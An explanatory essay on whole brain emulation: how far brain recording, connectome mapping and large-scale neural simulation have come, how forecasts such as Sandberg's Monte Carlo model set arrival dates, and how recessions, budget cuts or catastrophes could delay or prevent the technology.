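# How Societal Collapse or Competing Priorities Could Delay or Prevent Whole Brain Emulation

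## What whole brain emulation needs and how far it has come

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells connect and how each one behaves, and build a software model that works the way the original does. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and even the models of worms and flies leave out much of what an emulation would need. Proponents hope to use the technology to test treatments, study how neurons give rise to thought, or keep a copy of a person's mind. Developing it would take decades of steady funding, skilled labour and working industry, all of which a recession, a war or a collapse of society could interrupt. How much an interruption would matter depends on what the work consists of and how much of it remains.

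### Emulation and simulation

The usual definition of emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap written at Oxford University by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). An emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce a system's outward results, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation mimics just the results. The roadmap also defines the terms formally, treating a brain as a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for the inputs, and that yields an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the brain if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F and f are the same rule once the states of the two systems are paired. Taken literally, this is too strict for brains, because even three neurons can form a chaotic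 system, in which two nearly identical copies soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model may convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and views. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory trace itself or report that there was none. A diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a great many different systems could have produced the same pages.

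Scans taken from outside the skull have a milder form of the same problem. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model it will train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The model may be useful, but the imaging does not resolve single neurons, so the result will be a simulation in the sense used here.

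No one yet knows how much internal detail an emulation must reproduce. Max Schons, a physician who led the 2025 survey, argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that it must include the wiring between neurons, their activity, the way activity changes the wiring (plasticity), and at least some of the other cell types and the chemical systems, such as hormones, that modulate the brain. No existing model has all of these. Most of the cost estimates below are from Schons.

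The case that whole brain emulation is feasible rests on a hypothesis in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. It holds that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, as long as they had a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. If this is right, they need not wait for a theory of the mind, but collecting the inventory will still take laboratory work on an enormous scale. The project needs three capabilities: recording what a brain does, mapping how it is built, and running a model that combines the two.

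### Recording activity

To record neural activity in a living animal, researchers insert electrodes that pick up the electrical signals of nearby cells, or they engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active and film the glow through a microscope. The recordings show which neurons were active and when, ideally alongside what the animal was sensing and doing. Modellers use them to set the adjustable numbers in each model neuron, such as how fast it recovers after firing or how strongly it acts on the next cell across a synapse, the junction between two neurons. They hold back some recordings to test the finished model.

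No one has yet recorded a whole brain, meaning more than 90 percent of its neurons at once, in any animal at the level of single neurons and single spikes, the brief pulses by which neurons signal. Zanichelli and colleagues put the nearest attempts at about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, a worm with only about 300. Such imaging often takes between 1 and 30 readings a second, which is too slow to follow the firing of many neurons. Sessions last minutes or hours, and the animal usually has to be held still. Even the worm's small brain is hard to record as it crawls, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that no current software can track.

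The shortfall is much larger for mammals. Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 readings per neuron per second, which comes to 14 billion a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The best optical methods capture about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. A mouse would need 700 times as many, and a human 860,000 times as many. Faster cameras alone would not close the gap because light does not reach deep tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording entire mammalian brains to remain impractical for the foreseeable future.

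The plan for large brains is therefore to skip most of the recordings and infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Nobody can do this yet. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and every route to a human emulation he describes relies on it.

To learn how to translate structure into behaviour, researchers need data on both wiring and activity from the same animal. The most advanced attempt is *Fish Fire&Wire*, by the Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google. The teams filmed the brain of a six-day-old zebrafish while it performed several behaviours, then sliced and imaged the same brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) reports that activity and wiring can now be compared for a majority of these neurons. The map is still a draft, and Janelia expects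 correcting it to take about 35 person-years. Janelia is also moving much of its effort to *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish, in the hope of watching an entire brain at work. Its founding director called the move "a big, risky bet", and its leaders expect the number of scientists working on the fish to grow from about 10 to 100 or more, as NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reported.

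### Mapping structure

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. To make one, technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next. People proofread the traces, correcting places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces or fused two into one. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is much larger and more branched, can take 40 hours or more.

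Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fruit fly. In September 2026 a consortium published a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest finished map so far by number of neurons and the product of a ten-year partnership. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). Another team, led from Harvard and Princeton, had published its own map of an adult fly's central nervous system in June (AZoLifeSciences, *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections*, 2026).

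No one has mapped a complete mouse connectome. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its roughly 120,000 neurons. Google Research is helping to map another 2 to 3 percent in one of the 11 projects of a $150 million US National Institutes of Health programme. Researchers have imaged one cubic millimetre of the human brain, less than a millionth of the whole, and fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

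The field has improved most on cost. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, a 165-fold drop in four decades. Schons calculates that for a whole connectome to cost about $1 billion, the price must fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. The human target therefore requires a further 10,000-fold drop. Even this understates the gap, because the $100 figure is for small neurons. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

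Three recent advances make a steep fall in cost plausible, at least for the mouse. Expansion microscopy swells tissue with a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its finest structures. It also lets researchers label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show. The nonprofit E11 Bio tags neurons with combinations of proteins that give each cell something like its own colour, making its fragments easy to match. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds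 of millions. Both of his figures assume that the new methods will work as well on a whole brain as they have on small pieces, which nobody has tried yet.

The storage needed also grows with the amount of tissue. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and images of a human brain would fill more than two thousand times as much. The best recent compression methods can shrink such data by up to 128 times, but even at that rate a human brain would need roughly 16 exabytes or more.

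### Running the model

Modellers use the connectome and the recordings to build a program that represents each neuron as a set of equations. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models track the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. The program computes the activity of every model neuron from moment to moment. If modellers connect it to a simulated body, it also produces behaviour that they can compare with the animal's.

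Models based on the real wiring of a fly's brain can reproduce some simple behaviors. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley built a model on the connectome of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. When they fed sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from living flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced simple acts of feeding and grooming. However, most of the simulated neurons stayed inactive, and the model could not fly, court or learn. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a fly brain model controlling a simulated body that walks and grooms. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that this model cannot form memories either.

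Models at human scale, by contrast, lack biological detail. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took around ten hours. The group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real one has.

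Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have since run a larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice the Fudan total. It used more than 11 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They too derived the wiring from MRI. To fit the model into memory, the program regenerated synapses by a fixed procedure when needed instead of storing them. An emulation could not do this, because the connections in a particular person's brain follow no known formula and would have to be stored. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, estimate that their method could reach 20 billion neurons on the European machine JUPITER. They tested its scaling on a network with random wiring.

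Raw computing power is not holding back whole brain emulation. Schons estimates that simulating a brain with the simplest possible neuron models would take about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, with the movement of data between chips and memory as the main bottleneck. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm *C. elegans* has. Forty years later there is still no convincing emulation of the worm, because nobody has the measurements needed to set the parameters.

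### Cost and date

Schons proposes a sequence of emulations in which each success gives the confidence to attempt the next. A well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish brain, which has fewer than a million neurons, might take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human. At the upper end of these ranges, the first human emulation would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and arrive close to 2100.

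The estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation depends on microscope and storage prices continuing to fall for two decades. In the same essay, Schons extrapolates from the cost of a mouse connectome and estimates that, at current prices, a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

Other researchers provide less independent support than they first appear to. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was likely a few decades away, but its article presents the work of Schons's own team, which includes a member of the institute's staff. Januszewski and Jain, who build the tracing software at Google, say only that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". Forrest Collman, who works on mapping the mouse brain, told The New York Times (2025) that a map of the human brain was not coming "anytime soon". Neither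 remark rules out the 2040s, but they suggest that people who work directly on brain mapping are reluctant to name a year.

Schons expects modellers to pool measurements from many brains, since no single brain is likely to yield enough data. The first emulations would therefore probably reproduce a generic working human brain rather than a particular person's, which is less than "uploading" suggests. Strictly, they would not meet the 2008 definition, which starts from a particular brain. A model that reproduces one individual's mind, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a person emulation, would be a further step, and Schons's dates do not cover it.

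He also does not expect AI to shorten the schedule as much as its progress elsewhere might suggest. AI has already transformed neuron tracing, but chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be fixed, swollen, cut and imaged. This physical work requires people with years of training, and its dozens of steps must be done in order. It is expensive, a few hundred people worldwide do it, and it has barely begun. The fly or fish emulation that is supposed to justify emulating a mouse, and then a human, does not yet exist.

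## How forecasts set a date, and where a disruption enters them

Schons reached his dates by judging how long each stage of the work should take and what it should cost. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had already put explicit probabilities on similar stages, and later writers still quote his result, an even chance of emulation by 2064. His model repeated one calculation 100,000 times, each time with new random values for the unknown quantities, and counted how often each outcome occurred. Because he set out his assumptions, readers can check what the date depends on and whether a war or a depression could change it.

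### The latest of three dates

Each scenario yields three dates: when computers become powerful enough, when someone can scan a human brain in sufficient detail, and when neuroscientists can turn the scan into a working model. Emulation becomes possible once all three capabilities exist:

arrival date = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

The capability that arrives last is the bottleneck. The other two could arrive years earlier or later without changing the forecast date, as long as they still came before the last one.

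To find the hardware date, the model first draws the level of biological detail that an emulation must capture. The draws centre on detailed electrophysiology, roughly the electrical behaviour of the parts of each cell, and vary by about one level on the 2008 roadmap's scale. The level of detail determines C, the computing power needed to run the brain in real time. Next the model draws a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion. Finally it draws a curve M(t) for the computing power that one dollar buys in year t. The hardware date is the year in which M(t) × B = C.

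Sandberg generated the curves by resampling historical data on computing and fitting an S-shaped curve to each sample. Computing power per dollar therefore climbs steeply at first and later levels off, but the fits otherwise vary widely. For 2100, the middle 90 percent of them span about 37 powers of ten.

Sandberg assumed that scanning and neuroscience share a starting point, when laboratories move from exploratory scans of small samples to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. He assumed this would happen at some time within 30 years, by 2044. Scanning would then take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, a guess he based on the Human Genome Project. For neuroscience he used a standard deviation of 30 years. He calls this the hardest part to estimate, because researchers will learn what kind of problem they face too late for comparisons with similar problems to help a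 forecaster. He also assumed that the problem has a solution. Twelve of the 30 years have passed, and the industrial effort has arguably not begun.

In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives before 2053 in a quarter of the scenarios where it arrives at all, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three quarters. The chance that it arrives before 2040 is 2.4 percent. Hardware arrives last in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In 20 percent of all scenarios, computing levels off too early for emulation ever to arrive. Sandberg asks readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt" because the model mostly combines his own guesses.

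The model's ranking of bottlenecks has held up less well than its dates. Its budget covers only computers, as Sandberg himself points out, so scanning takes time but costs nothing. A first human connectome would cost $100 billion today, a hundred times the largest budget the model allows. Computing is now a serious obstacle only if simple model neurons are not enough. If an emulation has to track individual proteins, Sandberg's model suggests that computing will probably remain an obstacle permanently. On present evidence, though, scanning deserves much more than the model's 8 percent, so interrupting laboratory work would matter more than the model implies, and interrupting chip production would matter less.

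### The floor under computing costs

The 20 percent of scenarios that fail do so because of the S-shaped curve. If computing power per dollar levels off, the cost of computing has a floor. Sandberg circulated an earlier version of the model in which costs came close to this floor by about 2040, and the economist Robin Hanson objected. Hanson accepted that physics sets limits and that progress could slow, but he found it very hard to believe that costs would soon stop falling for good while artificial computing was still far more expensive than neurons, which do not look like optimal devices. He also complained that the money available to a project never grows in the model, as if economic growth had ended too.

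The share of failures depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. With the data in the earlier version, 51 percent of scenarios never reached emulation, and switching to another historical series cut this to 20 percent. Sandberg then tried removing the floor, conceding in an appendix that a rich enough civilisation might afford vast amounts of computing. On a purely exponential trend, computing power eventually passes any finite requirement, so no scenario fails for lack of hardware. Yet the median date moves back to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129.

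The slope of the new curve explains this result, which seems odd because removing an obstacle ought to bring the date forward. A single exponential follows the slow trend of the whole historical record and misses the faster progress after 2000, which an S-shaped curve can capture. With the exponential, hardware nearly always arrives last. Hanson's first objection therefore counts against the 20 percent, while the appendix shows that the choice of curve can move the median by half a century, five times as much as a ten-year interruption would move the 2064 forecast.

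His second objection, about the budget, makes little difference to the date while computing prices are still falling. A budget that grows by 2 percent a year is 2.7 times as large after 50 years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the extra money brings the hardware date forward by less than three years. Growth matters much more once computing stops getting cheaper, because a bigger budget is then the only way to buy more of it. At 2 percent a year, the budget would take about 116 years to grow tenfold. Some of the cases Sandberg counts as failures would succeed very late, if the economy kept growing for that long.

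### What the model leaves out

The model has no variable for a war, a depression or a collapse, and nothing in it can stop or go backwards. The level of detail an emulation needs and the computing power it requires are facts about brains, which no upheaval would change. Each scenario has a single budget that never falls. Computing power per dollar only rises, and slows only as it approaches its limit. Serious scanning research may start late, but once started, it continues until it succeeds. The model includes an estimate of how much energy an emulation would use, but not what that energy would cost or whether anyone could supply it.

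A forecaster could imitate a disruption by assuming a smaller budget, a later start or a longer period of research. Sandberg comes closest to this when he says that progress in neuroscience depends partly on funding, along with the choice of methods, luck and skill. His 30-year spread arguably allows for some bad luck with funding. But he did not derive it from any record of recessions or wars, and a spread cannot represent an event that sets back scanning, neuroscience and chip production in the same year.

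He also describes his dates as the earliest possible for emulation. In the model, somebody builds an emulation as soon as anyone can.

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, gave society a larger role. They asked whether emulation was plausible by 2063 and identified four requirements: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and an environment for it. They considered two factors the most uncertain: whether engineers would develop tiny probes able to collect large amounts of data inside a living brain, which remains an unsolved problem, and whether the culture surrounding emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these factors and thought the most likely was one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative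 ends. The second factor concerns how people would behave towards one another as the technology developed, but neither factor covers whether they would still have laboratories to develop it in.

Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation would need, and that the slowest one may be among those they leave out. Sandberg's three dates, for instance, do not cover the simulated body and environment that Eth and his co-authors list. He also left out data storage, because he expected it to be adequate many years before processors are. If he left out the slowest technology, emulation will arrive later than his model implies, and a disruption to that technology would cause a delay that the model does not account for.

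### How the condition gets lost

A forecaster may reasonably estimate when a technology would be ready if nothing went wrong, and leave others to judge how likely that is. But anyone who cites the estimate has to state that condition too, and in this case people have not. Sandberg gives a 50 percent chance of emulation before 2064 "(if it ever arrives)", and people tend to omit even this weaker condition.

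Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a philosophical critique of emulation, writes that Sandberg "estimates a 50% confidence level" that it will arise by 2064, and attributes this estimate to the success of connectomics. The paper omits Sandberg's assumption that neuroscientists could turn a scan into a working model. This omission is awkward because Mandelbaum doubts that a wiring diagram would be enough to reproduce a mind, and Sandberg's estimate does not address that doubt. The attribution is also doubtful, since Sandberg's model uses no data from connectomics and its most frequent bottleneck is computing.

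In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise give a probability of about 50 percent by 2064 without stating any condition. They credit it to the 2008 roadmap, which is six years older than the model. They add that the timing depends on which features of neurons prove essential. They are more careful about their main subject, artificial intelligence. In the introduction, they say that their analysis largely assumes current trends in investment and improvement will continue, and they warn that this is uncertain.

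If emulation never arrives in 20 percent of scenarios, and arrives by 2064 in half of the rest, the overall chance by 2064 is 40 percent, not 50. The chance reaches 50 percent only once emulation has arrived in 62.5 percent of the successful scenarios, which, judging from Sandberg's quartiles, happens in the early 2070s. In the data from the earlier version, 51 percent of scenarios fail, so the chance never reaches 50 percent. All of these figures assume no wars or depressions.

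Surveys of experts have treated disruption differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked AI researchers when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, and told them to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The resulting dates therefore leave out any delay from such a disruption. A 2025 survey of neuroscientists, *What are memories made of?*, gave no such instruction in its question about emulation. It asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated a human brain, with "Never" as one of the options. The median answers were 2075, 2125 and 2200, respectively. A neuroscientist who expected a major war could have given later dates to allow for it, but readers can't tell from the answers who did.

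For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience, a category that can include emulations but is much wider. The median estimate was a 65 percent chance that such a system would exist by 2100 and a 73 percent chance that one would ever exist. When respondents wrote about possible obstacles, by far the most common answer was a catastrophe that happens first. Some also mentioned a major technological setback, regulation, or a deliberate decision not to create digital minds.

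The percentages are of little use for predicting emulation, because respondents expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning. Caviola and Saad's reasoning about catastrophes is more relevant. They point out that the risk of a catastrophe accumulates over time, so accounting for it lowers the estimates for distant years more than those for near ones. Most forecasts put human emulation at mid-century or later, by which time considerable risk will have accumulated.

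### Delay and prevention

A disruption can delay emulation or prevent it. If T₀ is the date people would achieve emulation without the disruption and T₁ is the date they achieve it with the disruption, the delay is T₁ − T₀. Prevention means that T₀ exists but T₁ does not, because people never achieve emulation even though it was technically possible. The 20 percent of failures in Sandberg's model count as neither, because emulation would never be affordable in those scenarios, even in a peaceful and prosperous world.

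Forecasts with a deadline can blur the difference between delay and prevention. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast about AI, unusually includes a separate factor for war, pandemics and economic depression. It argues that if a very hard project succeeds within 20 years, it will probably do so near the end of them, so a setback of a few years can make it miss the deadline. Similarly, an emulation project on course for 2060 that lost five years to a recession would miss a 2064 deadline but still succeed in 2065.

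### What a halt costs

Suppose that hardware would arrive in 2045, scanning in 2050 and neuroscience in 2060. Emulation then arrives in 2060. If a crisis stops all work on scanning for ten years, the scanning date moves to 2060 and the arrival date does not move at all. If the same crisis stops neuroscience instead, emulation arrives in 2070. In general, halting one line of work for d years costs

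max(0, date of the halted work + d − original arrival date)

An 18-year halt to hardware development, for example, delays emulation by three years, because the computers would otherwise have been ready 15 years before the rest. A ten-year halt to all three delays it by ten years rather than thirty, because the delays overlap.

In the model, a very short halt to scanning alone would delay emulation only in the 8 percent of scenarios where scanning is the last requirement met. A longer halt would delay it in more scenarios. Postponing the start of the industrial effort would do more harm than either halt, because the model counts the time for both scanning and neuroscience from that start. In the example, a recession that delayed the start by ten years would also delay emulation by ten years.

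The calculation treats the three lines of work as separate, but neuroscientists learn from scans, and Sandberg suggests that a better forecast might include feedback between scanning and neuroscience. If neuroscientists needed five years of work with complete scans before they could build the model, the ten-year halt to scanning, which seemed to cause no delay, would delay emulation to 2065. The calculation also assumes that a halted field resumes where it stopped. If the researchers have found other jobs and their equipment has fallen into disrepair, a ten-year halt will set the field back by more than ten years.

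Which capability comes last also affects how much progress outsiders can see. If hardware comes last, Sandberg expects emulations of small animals to show well in advance that the method works. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough may happen suddenly, after a long period in which most people believed the field had made no progress. A government looking for savings would find it much easier to cut a field that seemed to be making no progress, and might do so shortly before the breakthrough.

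### What a smaller budget costs

The budget B enters the model through the condition M(t) × B = C. If a funder cuts B to a tenth, computing power per dollar has to rise tenfold to compensate. That takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, doublings, which is about 6.6 years at one doubling every two years. More generally, dividing the budget by k delays the project by D × log₂ k years, where D is the doubling time. The largest budget in the model is a thousand times the smallest, a difference of about 20 years.

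The cut, like a halt, matters only if it affects the bottleneck. In the example above, computers are ready 15 years before neuroscience is, so a 6.6-year wait for computers does not change the date. In many of Sandberg's scenarios where scanning or neuroscience comes last, a million dollars would by then buy enough computing to run several emulations, and in some scenarios billions of them.

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the delay could be longer or shorter than 6.6 years. A depression deep enough to cut research budgets by 90 percent would probably also reduce investment in chips. If computing power then doubled every three years instead of two, the delay would be ten years. If it stopped improving, the budget cut would prevent emulation rather than delay it. However, Sandberg notes that an emulation running slower than real time needs proportionally less computing power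 than C, the amount needed to run a brain in real time. With a tenth of the money, a team could therefore run its emulation at a tenth of the speed without any delay, as long as the model still fitted into memory.

The formula works badly for scanning, where the larger costs now lie. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen 165-fold since the first worm connectome, halving roughly every five and a half years. At that rate, making up for a tenfold cut in a mapping budget would take 18 years. It could take longer, because this estimate assumes that costs keep falling after the cut. Computing gets cheaper whether or not anyone is emulating brains, because the rest of the economy pays for better chips. But mapping has become cheaper largely because connectomics laboratories kept working on it, and a cut would hit those same laboratories.

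### The chance of arriving undisturbed

The two calculations so far assume that a disruption happens. To allow for the possibility that none does, suppose that a certain kind of disruption has a constant hazard rate h, meaning that it has a chance h of occurring in any year if it has not occurred before. The chance of avoiding it for T years is then (1 − h)^T, which is very close to exp(−hT) for small h. Over 40 years, the chance of avoiding it is 96 percent if the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, 82 percent if it is 0.5 percent, and 67 percent if it is 1 percent.

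These rates are only illustrations, but they show how much more vulnerable a distant forecast is to disruption than a near one. The table applies the rates to four dates, counting from 2026. The first represents the late 2040s, when Schons expects a human emulation if all goes well. The next two are the medians from Sandberg's main model and his exponential one, and the last is the neuroscientists' median.

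| Arrival date | Years to go | h = 0.1% a year | h = 0.5% a year | h = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 22 | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| 2064 | 38 | 96% | 83% | 68% |
| 2115 | 89 | 91% | 64% | 41% |
| 2125 | 99 | 91% | 61% | 37% |

The neuroscientists' row may count the risk of catastrophe twice, because some respondents may already have allowed for it. Sandberg's model contains no catastrophes, so it doesn't have this problem. It gave an unconditional 40 percent chance of emulation by 2064. About half of the scenarios that succeed by then do so by 2053, which is 27 years away. With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of reaching emulation by 2064 without a disruption falls to roughly 30 percent. Mandelbaum and the RAND review quote the chance as 50 percent. About ten points of the difference come from the condition they omit, and another ten from the hazard.

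The result depends on which events h covers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* puts the chance of a once-a-century event within 20 years at about 20 percent (the formula gives 18), and the chance of at least one out of five such events at 63 percent. The hazard rates of independent risks add up, so five events that each have a 1 percent chance per year have a combined rate of 5 percent per year, and the chance of avoiding all of them for 40 years is 14 percent. But most once-a-century events, such as a severe depression, would delay emulation rather than prevent it. Lumping them together with a global collapse produces an alarming probability but no estimate of how much time would be lost.

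The formula also assumes that the hazard rate is known and constant. In reality it may rise and fall, and one disaster may make the next more likely. Uncertainty about the rate also matters, and in this case it improves the odds. Suppose that the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent. The average is 1 percent, but the chance of 40 undisturbed years is 71 percent, compared with 67 percent if the rate were known to be 1 percent. For 99 years, the chance is 53 percent rather than 37. The odds improve because the lower rate raises the chance of a long undisturbed period by more than the higher rate reduces it.

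Arriving undisturbed is not the same as arriving. If r is the chance that people recover from the disruption and go on to build an emulation anyway, the chance that they ever build one is

exp(−hT) + (1 − exp(−hT)) × r

With a hazard rate of 1 percent, 40 years to go and a recovery probability r of one half, the formula gives about an 84 percent chance that emulation eventually arrives. Of that, 67 points are arrivals without a disruption, and the rest are delayed arrivals. The remaining 16 percent is the chance that a disruption prevents emulation. If recovery were certain, the formula would put that chance at zero for any hazard rate.

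Delays also make prevention more likely, because they lengthen T. If a recession adds ten years to a 40-year project, the chance of finishing before a disaster with a hazard rate of 1 percent per year drops from 67 to 61 percent.

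## Recessions and cuts to research budgets

A recession would affect some parts of the work on emulation more than others, because the parts have different funders. Consumers and businesses pay for faster chips, and governments pay for much of brain research. For a few tasks, the laboratories that want to map whole brains are almost the only customers.

### Who pays for each technology

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap sorts the technologies that emulation needs by what drives their development. Mass markets drive computing. Demand for computer games, virtual reality and medical simulation funds the software that could give an emulated brain a body and surroundings.

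Microscopy, image analysis and computational neuroscience depend on research funding and niche uses. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that such fields have less funding, more variable funding, and smaller groups of people doing the work.

The remaining tasks have little use outside emulation: handling large numbers of tissue blocks, scanning at high volume, recognising cell types and synapses automatically, and inferring from an image how a cell functions. Sandberg and Bostrom thought these tasks needed the most support and were the hardest to forecast, since few researchers worked on them. Some have gained support since 2008. Google develops tracing software, for example, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for trials of large-scale mouse brain mapping. But funding from a handful of sponsors can disappear much more easily than demand from a mass market.

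In a recession, people buy fewer phones and computers, and chipmakers may postpone new factories, but existing chips remain available and the industry has many kinds of customers. Cuts to grant-funded research come later, once tax revenues have fallen and legislators look for savings. Work specific to emulation depends on these grants and has no other customers. If NIH stopped funding equipment, other laboratories would still want better microscopes, but it is hard to think of another buyer for a system that can section and image an entire mouse brain.

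### What money can speed up

The length of the delay also depends on how strongly progress responds to funding, which Sandberg and Bostrom call funding elasticity. If scanning capacity or computing power is the bottleneck, a funder can buy more microscopes or processors and get results sooner. If the bottleneck is understanding how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, hiring twice as many researchers will probably not halve the wait.

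Suppose a field's pace of progress is proportional to B^ε, where B is its annual budget and ε is the elasticity. If ε is 1 for scanning, halving the budget halves the pace. With an ε of 0.3 for neuroscience, an arbitrary value chosen to represent a weak response, the same cut slows progress by only 19 percent. Five years at half the usual budget would then set scanning back 2.5 years and neuroscience just under one.

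Lost time is harder to make up in neuroscience than in scanning. If the funder pays double the original budget after the cut ends, scanning catches up in 2.5 years, and the extra spending equals what the cut saved. Neuroscience takes about four years at double the budget to regain its one lost year, and the extra spending is 1.6 times what the cut saved.

The formula probably understates the harm to neuroscience, because it treats the effects of cuts and increases as symmetrical. A laboratory that cannot pay its staff will not produce any insights, even though extra money may not produce them any sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that slow progress in one field can hold back others, partly by reducing demand for their results and making those fields harder to fund.

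Sandberg and Bostrom expect that if large sums arrive only after researchers have solved the fundamental problems, the money will go into scaling up methods that already work on a small scale. A recession at that stage would cause a long delay for each dollar withheld, but a later funder could make up much of the lost time by building more facilities.

### Research in past downturns

The Great Depression offers the best evidence on private research. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) studied 1.4 million US patents from 1910 to 1949, separating independent inventors from those who worked for firms. It compared counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 (71 percent of counties) with counties in the same state where none did. The two groups had followed similar trends before the crisis, so the crisis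 probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

Independent patenting fell 13 percent more in counties with bank suspensions than in other counties, and the gap lasted 70 years. Large firms patented relatively more in the counties with suspensions. Nationally, patents by independent inventors fell from 227,000 in the 1920s to 133,000 in the 1930s, while patents by firms rose from 156,000 to 172,000. The total fell by about 20 percent.

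Babina and her co-authors attribute much of the difference to finance. Independent inventors relied on their own savings and on wealthy people nearby, whereas established firms could pay for research out of profits. The researchers found similar effects with other measures of lost local capital, but not with retail sales or unemployment. The losses were largest among young inventors and lower-quality patents, and some young inventors apparently kept inventing inside large firms.

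In brain mapping, small organisations such as E11 Bio and Eon Systems most resemble the independent inventors, and Google most resembles the large firms. If a financial crisis closed the small organisations, a large company might hire their staff, as firms did in the 1930s. But those firms wanted inventions they could sell, and nobody yet sells emulations. Patents are also an imperfect guide to a field whose main products are often maps that anyone can download.

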